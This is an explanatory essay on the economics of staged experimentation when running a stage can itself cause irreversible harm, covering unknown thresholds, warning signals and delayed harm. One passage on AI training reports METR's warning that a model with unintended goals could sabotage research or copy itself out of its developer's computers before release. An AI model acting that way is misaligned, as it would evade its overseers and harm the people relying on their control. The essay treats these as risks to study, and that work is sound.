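# Staged experimentation when a stage can itself cause irreversible harm

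## What a stage is, and what changes when running it can do harm

Staged experimentation means carrying out an uncertain project as a sequence of experiments, called stages, and deciding after each one whether and how to continue. Oil companies survey the ground before they drill, drug companies try a compound on a few people before they try it on thousands, and investors give a new firm a little money before they give it a lot. Economists have a well-developed theory of when the next stage is worth running, in which the experimenter pays money for information.

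Running some stages can also do harm. The first dose of a new drug can injure the volunteer who takes it. Physicists who bring nuclear material close to a chain reaction can start one by mistake. Training a powerful AI system may produce one that does damage before its developers finish testing it. In such cases, the experiment meant to show whether the project is dangerous is itself dangerous, and some of the damage may be irreversible. One proposed safeguard, in AI and elsewhere, is to advance in steps small enough that no single one is likely to go badly wrong. Judging that proposal first requires the theory of harmless stages.

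### The classical staged project

Roberts and Weitzman (1981) gave the theory its usual form in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. They describe a project that must pass through a fixed series of stages, each of which costs money that can't be recovered. The benefit comes only at the end, and its size is unknown at the start, but each completed stage narrows the estimate. The experimenter can drop the project at any point and pay nothing more.

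A small example contains most of the idea. Stage one costs 10 and shows whether stage two, which costs 50, will return 100 or nothing. The two results are equally likely. An experimenter who must commit to both stages at the outset pays 60 for an even chance of 100, and so expects to lose 10. An experimenter who may decide after stage one pays 10, then half the time pays another 50 to collect 100, and half the time stops. That plan has an expected value of

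−10 + ½ × (100 − 50) = 15.

The gap of 25 between the two plans is the value of the option to abandon. All of it comes from the bad half of the cases, where the experimenter saves the 50 that stage two would have cost.

In those cases the 10 spent on stage one earns no return, and a critic may call it wasted. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D Strategy for Synfuels*, work through a similar two-stage example and reject that criticism, because the option to stop early is what makes the project worth starting. They were arguing against the all-or-nothing "crash program" mentality in American energy policy.

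Roberts and Weitzman's general result covers projects with very many small stages. Let μ be the current best estimate of the final benefit, σ the standard deviation around that estimate, and C the expected cost of all the stages still to come. If the benefit follows a normal distribution, and σ shrinks in proportion to C as the project advances, the experimenter should continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

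where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that lie above μ. It rises with σ, so the rule favours going on when much is still unknown. With C at 50 and σ at 100, the experimenter should continue even if the best estimate of the benefit is a loss of 50, before counting what the remaining stages cost. This sounds reckless, but the good outcomes stay in the calculation while the bad ones drop out, since the experimenter can stop before they arrive.

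Weitzman and colleagues used the rule to assess whether the US government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. For a programme costing $10 billion, they calculated that the government should keep going as long as it expected the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. If the government had to decide once and for all, any expected premium would have ruled the programme out.

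Other fields show how much the option to stop early can be worth. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) gives a rough figure for drugs. About 7% of projects get from discovery to approval, and late trials take about 80% of the total cost, so a firm that drops its failures early saves about 74% (93% × 80%) of the cost of committing to every stage. This overstates the saving, because it assumes that every failure comes before the late trials. In venture capital, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) found that about 55% of the American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return. In the paper's worked example, a project with a 1% chance of success is not worth funding as a single bet, but an investor should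 still pay up to $89 for a test that reveals whether the chance is 10% or zero.

Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Search with Planning*, object that Roberts and Weitzman treat access to the next stage as free, whereas real firms must reserve equipment, staff and permits in advance. Their model includes the cost of that access. In their oil-drilling example, a firm that has already paid for access to the third stage stops before it if the first two have yielded at least 80, while a firm that must still buy access stops at 60. They say the same structure fits a laboratory that trains and deploys an AI model and must pay in advance for computing power, data and capacity for safety evaluation. These costs are all still payments, and running a stage in their search model harms nobody.

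### A stage that can cause a loss

Now change one thing in the example. Stage one still costs 10 and still shows whether stage two will pay, but it also carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes a loss L and ends the project. The expected value of the staged plan becomes

−10 + 0.99 × ½ × (100 − 50) − 0.01L = 14.75 − 0.01L,

which is negative once L exceeds 1,475. The table sets this beside the plan that commits to both stages at the outset, on the assumption that an accident in stage one leaves the 50 for stage two unspent.

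| | Commit to both stages | Decide after stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one is harmless | −10 | 15 |
| Stage one has a 1% chance of a loss L | −10 − 0.01L | 14.75 − 0.01L |

The option to abandon is worth almost as much as before, 24.75 instead of 25, but it does not reduce L, which enters both plans in the same way. Without the accident, an experimenter who commits to both stages can lose 60, while one who may abandon can lose only 10, so the option caps losses of money. With the accident, the worst result under either plan is a loss of 10 + L, because the loss happens while stage one is running, before the experimenter can decide to abandon.

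Roberts and Weitzman write that the value of a project under the best policy "can never be strictly negative", because the experimenter can always terminate and get zero. This no longer holds when a stage can cause irreversible harm, because terminating after an accident yields −L. The experimenter can still secure zero by never running stage one, but must make that choice before having any information to base it on.

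The classical model allows for harm only at the end of the project. Roberts and Weitzman let the final benefit be negative, but add that nobody would observe a negative benefit because the experimenter would stop first. Weitzman and colleagues count polluted air and lost wilderness among the costs of a coal-fuel industry, but they attach those costs to the finished industry, which the government can decline to build. The problem changes when the harm comes from running the experiment rather than from using its result.

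The size of L matters so much because L can be arbitrarily large, while the gain from learning is limited. In this example, that gain can't exceed 25, however informative stage one is. If L is a million, the staged plan is worth running only when the chance of an accident is below about 1 in 67,000. Before the first run, an experimenter would need good reason to believe the chance is that small.

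For a single stage with a known chance of harm, expected harm can be added to the stage's other costs and the usual method applied. The calculation above does this by charging stage one 10 for the money and 0.01L for the risk. This approach is inadequate for a sequence of stages whose danger is uncertain. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, what the experimenter learns along the way is "not useful for determining future running costs"; it only helps estimate the benefit. When stages are dangerous, the experimenter often most needs to learn the risk of the next stage, which may depend on how far that stage goes.

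### Terms

*Step size* is how far a stage goes beyond what anyone has tried, whether in the dose of a drug, the stock of a pollutant, or the computing power or capability of an AI system. A *stopping rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which the experimenter runs no further stages. *Irreversible harm* is a loss that no later decision can undo, even abandoning the project. An *unknown threshold* is an uncertain level beyond which an experiment triggers a catastrophe. The *hazard rate* is the chance of triggering the catastrophe per unit of further advance, given that nothing has triggered it so far. A *proxy experiment* is a safer substitute for the dangerous stage, such as a simulation, a small model or an isolated test.

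### Three questions

In the classical model, the size of each stage hardly matters. Roberts and Weitzman make the stages infinitely small only because that simplifies the mathematics. Smaller stages do the experimenter no harm in their model, since they only add chances to stop, which the experimenter can ignore. Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four stopping points are, in practice, as good as infinitely many. When the threshold for harm is unknown, how far each stage should go is an open question. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere, ten steps of one unit carry about the same total risk as one step of ten units. The smaller steps carry less risk only if the experimenter learns something along the way about where the danger lies and acts on it.

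The experimenter must also decide how long to wait before the next stage. Weitzman and colleagues call their model "essentially timeless", which is a fair simplification when a stage is only a purchase of information, because the experimenter can decide once the result comes in. Harm may take longer to appear. A drug can damage an organ months after the dose, so an experimenter who moves on quickly may run two more stages before the damage from the first appears. Waiting would reveal the damage but delay whatever good the project would do.

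Roberts and Weitzman fix the order of the stages, but note that an experimenter who can choose the order should start with the stages that yield the most information per unit of cost. Their examples are seismographic tests before building an oil rig and wind-tunnel tests on small models before building an aircraft. The case for such substitutes is stronger when a stage can do harm. Suppose L is 1,000, so that the dangerous version of stage one leaves the project worth 4.75. A harmless proxy experiment that gave the same information would be the better choice at any price up to 20.25, about twice what the dangerous stage costs in money. Engineers can learn a great deal about a wing from a wind tunnel, but a proxy that leaves out whatever makes the real stage dangerous may provide little information about the danger.

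AI training raises all three questions, because a model may be able to act during training and testing, before anyone decides to release it. A developer who tests a finished model and then decides whether to release it is following the classical plan, which treats training and testing as harmless and release as the risky stage. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that testing just before release is too late, because a system with goals its developers did not intend could try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while still in training or internal use. METR also called training "much less reversible" than release, since a company can withdraw a model from public use but the trained model can still be stolen. OpenAI has since moved towards the same view of training. In July 2026,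 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it reported that it had paused internal access to an unreleased model after failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward.

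## Models of an unknown threshold: when smaller steps lower the risk and when they do not

In the simplest model of a dangerous sequence of stages, catastrophe begins at one fixed but unknown level. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, trace this approach to Kemp (1976), who asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. In papers from 1994 to 1996, Tsur and Zemel applied it to environmental catastrophes such as seawater seeping into groundwater, which permanently spoils a coastal reservoir if people pump it too low. People know the levels they have already tried are safe, but they can find out about lower ones only by pumping further.

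### Where to stop

The experimenter in these models holds some level, which could be the amount of water drawn each year or the dose of a drug. Higher levels pay more, up to the threshold. The experimenter doesn't know where the threshold is, but has a probability distribution for it. Let f(x) be the density of that distribution at level x, and F(x) the probability that the threshold lies below x. The hazard rate is then

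h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)),

where dividing by 1 − F(x) allows for every level up to x having proved safe.

Let g(x) be the gain per unit from going slightly higher. Let D(x) be the damage, meaning the value of staying safely at x minus whatever value is left after a catastrophe. The experimenter should advance until

g(x) = h(x) × D(x).

Below this point, another unit gains more than it puts at risk, and above it the reverse holds. Liski and Salanié credit the result to Tsur and Zemel (1994) and prove it under weaker assumptions.

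Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The payoff is the level held, and a crossing costs 40 on top of the loss of that level. Once the experimenter has safely reached x, the threshold must lie somewhere in the remaining 100 − x units, so the hazard rate is 1/(100 − x). The damage is x + 40, and one more unit gains 1. The condition becomes

1 = (x + 40) / (100 − x),

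which gives x = 30. An experimenter who starts at 0 and advances to 30 succeeds 70% of the time and expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9. Stopping at 20 or at 40 gives 8.

In this model, a 30% risk of catastrophe is worth taking only because the loss from the catastrophe is fairly small. If crossing the threshold caused a loss of 100 instead of 40, the experimenter should never leave 0.

Under this rule, an experimenter who inherits a level of 60, already known to be safe, should stay there, even though nobody starting from 0 should go that far. Advancing would risk too much, and retreating would give up payoff without removing any risk. Liski and Salanié describe a range of levels at which staying put is the best policy.

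### Why splitting the advance gains nothing

The experimenter learns from each successful step that the level just tried is safe, but learns nothing about how near the threshold is. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, calls this affirmative learning. His example is blowing up a balloon. Anyone who has blown up other balloons has a good idea of what size is safe, but nobody knows when this one will burst.

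Under affirmative learning, the chance of surviving an advance depends only on where it starts and ends. An experimenter who goes from 0 to 30 in a single step survives with probability 70/100. One who takes thirty steps of one unit survives the first with probability 99/100, the second with probability 98/99, and so on:

99/100 × 98/99 × … × 70/71 = 70/100.

Having thirty chances to stop does not make the thirty steps safer. While the project lasts, the experimenter can learn only that the latest step was safe, and can decide in advance how to respond to that. If going to 30 was right at the start, it is still right at 10 and at 20. Here the bad news is the catastrophe itself, whereas in Roberts and Weitzman's staged project bad news could arrive in time to abandon the project.

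A run of successes doesn't make the next step safer either. In the example, the hazard rate rises from 1% per unit at the start to about 1.4% at 30, because the threshold must lie in the range that remains. An experimenter who survives the advance to 30 should stop there.

Diekert proves a stronger result for an experimenter who prefers to have benefits sooner. If crossing the threshold does the same damage however far the step goes past it, any experimenting should happen in a single step at the start. Postponing part of the risk never justifies splitting the step, even though someone who goes to 15 this year and 30 next year gets a year at 15 after taking only half the risk. If the step from 15 to 30 is worth taking next year, it is worth taking now, because its risk is smaller when judged from the start (15 in 100) than from halfway (15 in 85), and the higher payoff begins a year earlier.

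Limiting the size of each step may barely reduce the total risk. Diekert solves a version of the model in which each year's payoff is the square root of the level held. If the threshold is somewhere between 0 and 100, and next year's payoff is worth 95% of this year's, then under his formula an experimenter goes straight from 0 to about 35.1. If nobody may advance by more than 10 a year, the experimenter goes to 10, 20 and 30, and then takes a last step to about 34.6. The limit spreads the advance over four years but reduces the total risk only from 35.1% to 34.6%, and it does so because the experimenter has more to lose by the time of the last step.

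Diekert acknowledges that people rarely manage real resources by taking one bold step and then showing permanent restraint, and he attributes this to features his basic model omits. His one-step result still holds when either delayed harm or rival users are added, though both raise new problems. He also assumes that no information arrives from elsewhere while the experimenter waits. Such information would be a reason to wait, but not in itself a reason to take smaller steps.

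The threshold may also move. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, contrast a fixed but unknown threshold with a random one. With a random threshold, a level that was safe last year may not be safe this year. The experimenter therefore learns nothing from surviving, and no level is completely safe. The risk depends on how high the level is and how long the experimenter stays there, so small steps have no advantage of their own in this model either.

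### Damage that grows with overshoot

Overshoot is how far past the threshold a step lands. So far, overshooting by one unit has been as bad as overshooting by twenty. Suppose each unit of overshoot adds 2 to the loss from crossing. A single step to 30 that crosses the threshold lands 15 units past it on average, which adds 30 to the loss. That happens 30% of the time, so the expected extra loss is 9, which cancels the expected gain. Steps of one unit overshoot by only half a unit on average, so their expected extra loss is 0.3.

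Small steps raise the expected payoff here, but they don't make a crossing less likely. An experimenter limited to a single step would now go only to 15 and expect a payoff of 4.5. One who can take unit steps would still go to 30 and expect 8.7, but would run twice the risk of a crossing, 30% instead of 15%. Leaving aside the lost level, the expected harm from crossings is also higher, at 12.3 compared with 8.25. Small steps reduce the harm done on the way to a given endpoint, but they also make a more distant endpoint worth the risk.

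Diekert discusses two earlier models in which gradual learning is best for this reason. In Rob (1991), firms build capacity for a market of unknown size. Building too much costs far more than building too little several times, so they expand over several periods. Lemoine and Traeger (2014) study climate policy with an unknown temperature threshold, where the damage is greater the further the temperature goes past it. Li and colleagues explain that the threshold in that model is equally likely to lie anywhere between the current temperature and an upper bound, so a given amount of warming becomes more dangerous as the temperature nears the bound. The best carbon tax therefore rises faster than the economy grows.

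Diekert points out that some of the gradualism in Lemoine and Traeger's model arises because the economy can't adjust its capital instantly, so it would have to move in stages even if overshoot did no extra damage. A careful planner's gradual advance is therefore weak evidence that gradual steps are safer. He also cites Costello and Karp (2004), who study pollution quotas when the cost of cutting pollution is unknown. In their model, going too far does no additional harm, and all the experimenting happens in the first period.

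Advancing in several steps is worthwhile only if a smaller overshoot prevents more loss than the delay causes. In Diekert's own example, crossing the threshold stops a resource from replenishing itself, but its owner can still use up what is left. A larger overshoot leaves less, so a single owner does best to advance in several steps. A less patient owner covers a larger share of the distance in the first step.

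Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, find a similar division in a harder problem, where the level also fluctuates at random. In singular control problems, a decision-maker can change a level in sudden jumps as well as gradually. Here the decision-maker draws down a reserve, such as an animal population or a firm's cash. If the reserve falls to an unknown tipping point, it becomes permanently less productive but can still be used. Only a new low risks reaching the tipping point or gives information about where it is, because every higher level has already proved safe.

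The best policy depends on how much reserve the decision-maker would want to keep after tipping. If that amount is no greater than the planned new low, a single jump is best, because a decision-maker who passed the tipping point would want to draw the reserve down at least that far anyway. But if the decision-maker would want to keep more, a jump can leave the reserve too small. Ideally, they would stop exactly at the tipping point, but its location is unknown.

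Décamps and colleagues show that in this second case there may be no best policy. The decision-maker should jump to the level where regret begins and then draw the reserve down continuously and as fast as possible, but whatever rate they choose, a faster one would be better. This amounts to taking extremely small steps extremely quickly. The small steps limit the overshoot, and going slowly adds no benefit as long as the decision-maker sees the tipping point as soon as it is reached.

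If a catastrophe destroys everything, overshooting the threshold by more adds little damage. This argument for small steps is therefore strongest for harms that vary in severity, and it weakens as the loss approaches total.

### A warning before the threshold

A warning signal is an observable change that appears before the experimenter crosses the threshold. With such a signal, learning is no longer affirmative, because the experimenter learns something about how near the threshold is. Diekert leaves these signals to future work, but the uniform example shows how much they could matter.

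Suppose an unmistakable warning appears whenever the level is within 10 units below the threshold. If there is no warning at 20, the threshold is above 30, so a step of 10 is safe. An experimenter who advances in steps of 10 and stops at the first warning never crosses the threshold. The average level reached is 45, five times the expected payoff without a warning.

With steps of 20, the experimenter can jump over the warning zone. If the threshold is at 35, the experimenter sees no warning at 20, moves to 40, and crosses it. The same happens for half of all possible thresholds. An experimenter who keeps taking steps of 20 until a warning appears therefore crosses half the time and has an expected gain of zero, which is worse than stopping at 30 with no warning system.

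| Policy | Chance of crossing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No warning system, stop at 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Steps of 10 until a warning appears | 0% | 45 |
| Steps of 20 until a warning appears | 50% | 0 |
| Steps of 20 until a warning appears, but never beyond 40 | 20% | 18 |

The last row shows that a warning can still be useful when the steps are too long for it, if the experimenter also sets a limit in advance. The danger is that the experimenter will treat the absence of a warning as permission to continue.

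This is the only change considered here that eliminates the risk, but it does so only if the warning always comes, comes early enough, and is recognised by the experimenter before the next step. The experimenter must also know how wide the warning zone is to choose a safe step size, and that width may be as uncertain as the threshold itself. If the zone is 5 units wide instead of 10, steps of 10 units miss half of the warnings.

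### Crossings that can be repaired

The damage from crossing a threshold can sometimes be undone. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study a pollutant that causes harm above an unknown level, which the manager can reverse at a cost. They find that the best sequence of experiments may cross the threshold several times before the manager stops experimenting. Less patient managers experiment less, but higher repair costs do not always reduce experimentation.

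Repeated trials help when a crossing can be repaired, because the experimenter can use what the crossing reveals. Suppose that in the uniform example repairing a crossing subtracts 10 from the gain, and the experimenter can then return to the last safe level. The best single trial goes to 45 and has an expected gain of about 20. A second trial, which added nothing when the crossing was irreversible, raises this to at least 28, because the experimenter can try a higher level after a success or a lower one after a crossing.

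The stopping condition still applies, but the damage is now only 10, the cost of the repair. Another trial is worth making as long as the threshold could lie anywhere in a range wider than 10. The early trials should be large, to narrow the range quickly. Repeated trials are valuable because they give a chance to learn from a mistake, which doesn't require each trial to be small.

In *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, Bond and Loomis (2008) found that deliberate experiments to learn about a threshold were worthwhile across a wide range of conditions, but that their expected benefit was small. They modeled a lake that starts recycling phosphorus once the concentration passes one of two possible levels. The expected readings differ only when the concentration is between the two levels, so the manager must go above the lower one to learn anything. Even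 then, random variation in the phosphorus flowing in makes it hard to tell which level is the true threshold.

The possibility of repair can't justify small steps towards an irreversible catastrophe. It may still justify experiments that risk lesser harms, if the experimenter has good reason to believe that they can't cause anything worse.

### Protection that improves between steps

In all these models, the experimenter can learn about the hazard rate but can't change it. In practice, people also use early stages to build better protection. Suppose an experimenter pauses at 15 and develops a safeguard that halves the hazard rate from there on. The total risk of harm from going to 30 falls from 30% to about 23%.

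The pause helps only if the experimenter has to work at 15 to develop the safeguard. If the experimenter could have built it at the start, doing so would have cut the total risk to about 16%. Small steps are therefore valuable when the experimenter learns at one level how to make the next level safer, and applies that knowledge before moving on.

Better protection also makes the experimenter want to go further. With the hazard rate halved beyond 15, the stopping point moves from 30 to about 53. An experimenter who stops there faces a total risk of about 37%, more than before the safeguard existed. The expected payoff roughly doubles, from 9 to 19, so the decision is rational on the model's terms. But if the aim is to make a catastrophe less likely, someone also has to limit how far the experimenter goes.

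### Four conditions

Anyone who claims that advancing in small steps reduces the danger needs to show that at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Damage grows with overshoot, so that barely crossing the threshold does much less harm than going far beyond it.
2. A reliable warning signal appears before the threshold, over a range at least as wide as the step, and the experimenter notices it and stops.
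3. The experimenter can repair a crossing at an acceptable cost and learn from it, which rules out irreversible harm.
4. Experience at one level makes it possible to build protection that was not available earlier, and the experimenter builds it before taking the next step.

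## Models of delayed harm: how long to wait between steps

Most of the models above assume that an experimenter who crosses the threshold finds out at once, but many harms take longer to appear. Warming may already have committed the Greenland ice sheet to melting, and we might not know for a long time. Biologists speak of an "extinction debt" when habitat loss has doomed species that are still alive. With such delays, a period without visible harm after a step is only weak evidence that the step was safe.

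Liski and Salanié build their model around such a delay. The experimenter can raise or lower a level over time. Going above an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which the experimenter sees only when it appears, after a random delay. They compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks first and breaks later. The harm depends on how far the skater is from the shore when the ice breaks. A skater who hears the crack can turn back, but the experimenter in the model gets no warning when the level crosses the threshold.

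### The legacy of the past

Liski and Salanié use the term *legacy of the past* for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet appeared. To calculate it, they start with the probability that nothing has appeared by date t:

p(t) = 1 − F(m) + ∫ e^(−λ(t − T(s))) f(s) ds.

Here m is the highest level tried so far, T(s) is the date when the level first passed s, and λ is 1 divided by the mean delay. The first part, 1 − F(m), covers cases where the experimenter has not yet crossed the threshold. The integral, which runs over all thresholds s below m, covers cases where the experimenter has crossed it but the harm has not yet occurred. The legacy is the integral divided by p(t).

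The formula assumes an exponential delay, which means that a pending catastrophe is as likely to appear next month as it was in the first month. Suppose that a single step has a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe and that the mean delay is one year. If nothing has appeared after t years, the legacy is

0.1e^(−t) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−t)).

This is 10% immediately after the step, 3.9% after one year and 1.5% after two. It falls below 1% after 2.4 years.

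There is a shortcut for a single step. Each mean delay that passes quietly divides the odds of a pending catastrophe by about 2.7, so the necessary wait is

mean delay × ln(odds now / acceptable odds).

Reducing the legacy from 1 in 10 (odds of 1:9) to 1 in 100 (odds of 1:99) takes ln 11, or about 2.4, mean delays. Reducing it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 takes about seven.

### What waiting changes

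Waiting can't prevent a catastrophe that a step has already triggered, so it doesn't change how dangerous the step was at the start. After 2.4 years, about 9.1 percentage points of the original 10% have become visible catastrophes, and 0.9 points are still pending. The legacy falls because most of the triggered catastrophes have already happened.

We can illustrate the effect of waiting with the earlier example, in which the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. An experimenter plans to go to 30 in three steps of 10 and stay there, but takes no further step once harm appears. The mean delay before harm appears is again one year.

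| | A step every month | A step every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of triggering a catastrophe | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that nothing has appeared just after the third step | 98% | 82% |
| Legacy at that point, if nothing has appeared | 28% | 14% |
| Average level held when harm appears | 29 | 21 |

The fast experimenter almost always reaches 30 with a clean record, but that record is almost no evidence of safety because harm has had no time to appear. The slow experimenter's clean record is better evidence. Waiting also usually lets harm from an early step appear before the experimenter has gone much higher, which reduces the damage if it grows with the level. If the damage is the same at every level, the slow experimenter has given up years of higher payoffs and gained no safety.

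As in the models without a delay, surviving one step doesn't make the next one safer. If no harm appears during a long wait at 10, the chance that the threshold lies between 10 and 20 rises from 10% to about 11%.

### When a higher legacy calls for boldness

Liski and Salanié show that the right response to a high legacy depends on whether holding back would reduce the damage. They compare two levels. The first, which can be called the *search limit*, is where the experimenter would stop if sure that nothing was pending. It satisfies the earlier stopping condition with one change:

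g(x) = k × h(x) × D(x), where k = λ / (λ + r).

The factor k discounts the damage at interest rate r because it arrives late. The second, the *bracing level*, is what the experimenter would aim for if sure that a catastrophe was coming. It satisfies

g(x) = k × D′(x),

where D′(x) is the extra damage from being one unit higher when the catastrophe appears.

The first theorem applies when the experimenter starts low and the bracing level is above the search limit. This happens when holding back does little to limit the damage. The best policy never lowers the level, and it ends somewhere between the search limit and the bracing level, where

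g(x) = k × [(1 − π) × h(x) × D(x) + π × D′(x)]

and π is the legacy. If nothing is pending, going further risks triggering a catastrophe. If one is already pending, going further only makes it somewhat worse. A higher legacy puts more weight on the second case, so the experimenter goes further and collects the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

They illustrate it with a pandemic in which too many infections could collapse the health system. In one version, the search limit is 50 infections, in the model's units, and the bracing level is 110. Solving the condition with their numbers gives a final level of about 60 when the legacy is 25%, and about 73 when it is 50%. In their carbon budget model, the best policy above a critical legacy is to keep emitting as fast as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

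Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, find similar behaviour in a model where crossing the threshold starts a constant risk of losing all future payoffs. In their numerical example, someone who cared only about the present would choose an action of 2. A decision-maker who knows the threshold is ahead starts at 0.59, while one who thinks there is a 90% chance they have already passed it starts at 1.85. If no catastrophe comes, the second decision-maker comes to think it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, and so becomes more careful. After about five mean delays, this decision-maker acts more cautiously than the first.

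A catastrophe that destroys everything falls under the first theorem, because no retreat can make it milder. When the loss is big enough, an experimenter with no legacy should still never take the first step. But someone who believes the harm is already on its way has less reason to stop, so anyone who wants to continue has a motive to believe it.

Discounting also makes the experimenter go further, because the model gives less weight to later losses, even though the catastrophe is just as bad when it comes. At an interest rate of 5%, the discount factor k is about 0.95 for a mean delay of one year and 0.29 for a delay of 50 years. In the earlier example, the best search limit rises from 30 with no delay to 32 with the shorter delay and 69 with the longer one. For someone who thinks that a catastrophe matters equally whenever it happens, k is 1 and this part of the result does not apply.

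### When a higher legacy calls for retreat

The second theorem covers the opposite case, where the bracing level is below the search limit because a lower level would greatly reduce the damage. If the legacy is high enough, the experimenter should retreat first. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the experimenter can go back up. The final level is the search limit, or the highest level already tried if that is higher. The legacy affects only the length and depth of the retreat, not the final level. The theorem assumes that the best path stays below the level that would be ideal in a world without catastrophes, and below any level certain to trigger one.

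In the pandemic model, a planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths might start with 230 infections. The best response to any legacy above zero is a complete lockdown, followed by a gradual reopening that lets infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer.

In the carbon-budget model, an experimenter who has already passed the search limit should stay put if g is greater than π × k × D′ and retreat otherwise. If the discounted extra damage, k × D′, is 20 times the gain g, the cutoff is a legacy π of 5%. Someone who takes over immediately after a step with a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe should then retreat. With a mean delay of one year, someone who takes over at the same level after nine months without a catastrophe can stay. The decision therefore depends on the dates of the earlier steps as well as the current level.

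Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy may explain why the Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, and Liski and Salanié interpret this as belief in a high legacy. Finland and Norway imposed stricter measures early, as if there were still time to prevent a catastrophe. This explanation is plausible, but Liski and Salanié do not test it against others.

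In this model, the experimenter can lower the level again. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study permanent steps. Liski and Salanié describe the paper's model as one in which capacity can only grow, and the danger is having too much of it if the market turns out to be poor. How fast information arrives depends on past expansions but not on their exact timing. Each addition therefore has some value as an experiment, even though it is permanent. The information comes from the profits that the existing capacity earns, and the worst outcome is wasted investment. An experimenter facing a delayed catastrophe has no such stream of evidence, because they can observe only whether the catastrophe has appeared.

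### Whether a fixed cap can help

An experimenter who follows Liski and Salanié's best policy must track the current level, the highest level ever tried, and the probability of having survived this long. That probability depends on when each step took place. In practice, decision-makers change, and later ones may know the current level but not its history. In the example of the single 10% step, a new decision-maker who ignores two years without harm will estimate the legacy at 10% instead of 1.5%.

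Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have studied in several papers whether a fixed limit on early actions could help. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020), they argue that it can when nobody can tell whether the threshold has already been crossed. The decision-maker wants to promise to keep future actions low, because this makes survival more likely and so makes the future worth more. Later, the same decision-maker has a reason to break the promise and act more boldly. If everyone could see a crossing as it happened, the original plan would remain the best one and a limit would only do harm.

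The cap in that paper stays fixed for a set period, like the four-year ban on growing genetically modified crops that, according to the paper, Switzerland voted for in 2017. The cap prevents the decision-maker from breaking the promise, but also from adjusting to what they learn in the meantime. Martimort and Guillouet find that the cap is worth having when the threshold is unlikely to be crossed early, because the threshold then seems far away and decision-makers are tempted to start too fast.

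A later version of the work, *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), weakens this argument. It shows that successive decision-makers with the same goals can follow the best policy without a cap if they can see what their predecessors did, because they can then work out the probability that a predecessor has already crossed the threshold. If they can't see past actions, they act too cautiously, though the paper's simulations suggest that this lowers social welfare only slightly.

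*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) makes a different case for a cap. In its model, the threshold is either zero, so that the danger is present from the start, or a known higher level. Each new decision-maker starts with the same fixed belief about which is true and ignores the evidence from survival so far. If they overestimate the chance that the threshold is zero, they see little point in restraint and act too boldly. An early cap then helps, at least when the higher level is either very near or very far. If they underestimate the chance, they may be too cautious, and a minimum level of activity could be better than a cap.

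This result supports using a cap to counter fatalism and gives a formula for how strict it should be, but doesn't establish how long it should last. The proof covers only a limit that applies for an arbitrarily short time at the start, and it assumes that retreating can't reduce the damage. Where retreat would help, Liski and Salanié's second theorem suggests that overestimating the legacy would make decision-makers too cautious at first, so a cap wouldn't correct their mistake. Guillouet and Martimort add that institutions with a long memory have less need for blunt caps. A reliable record of every step and its date would let a new decision-maker calculate the legacy instead of guessing it.

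### When the delay is not exponential

All the waiting times above depend on the assumption that the delay is exponential. Liski and Salanié also assume that the delay doesn't depend on where the threshold is, and say both assumptions are "clearly made for tractability". A reader can try other delays for the single 10% step by replacing e^(−t) in the legacy formula with the chance that a triggered catastrophe would still be hidden after t years.

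The table compares the original case with two alternatives. In the first, the mean delay is still one year, but the distribution has a long tail, and the chance that the harm is still hidden after t years is (1 + 2t)^(−3/2). In the second, the delay is exponential, but the experimenter doesn't know whether its mean is one year or ten and considers the two equally likely.

| Delay | Wait until legacy is below 1% | Wait until legacy is below 0.1% |
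|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean one year | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| Long-tailed, mean one year | 2.0 years | 11 years |
| Exponential, mean either one or ten years | 17 years | 40 years |

A long tail doesn't always require a longer wait. In the second row, more of the catastrophes appear early, so the legacy falls below 1% sooner than in the original case. The tail matters when the experimenter needs to be very sure, such as when a catastrophe would cause an enormous loss. Uncertainty about the mean is a bigger problem in this example, and it is hard to tell a safe step from a slow catastrophe by observing a quiet period. An experimenter who assumed a mean of one year would move on after 2.4 years believing that the legacy was 1%, when it was really 4.6%.

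The delay may also depend on how far the experimenter overshot the threshold. Suppose the mean delay is ten years divided by the number of units of overshoot. Harm then comes after one year on average if the experimenter lands ten units past the threshold, but after ten years if they land one unit past it. Harm from small steps would tend to appear later, so the experimenter would have to wait much longer after each one to learn the same amount. Taking smaller steps at shorter intervals would leave many of them untested.

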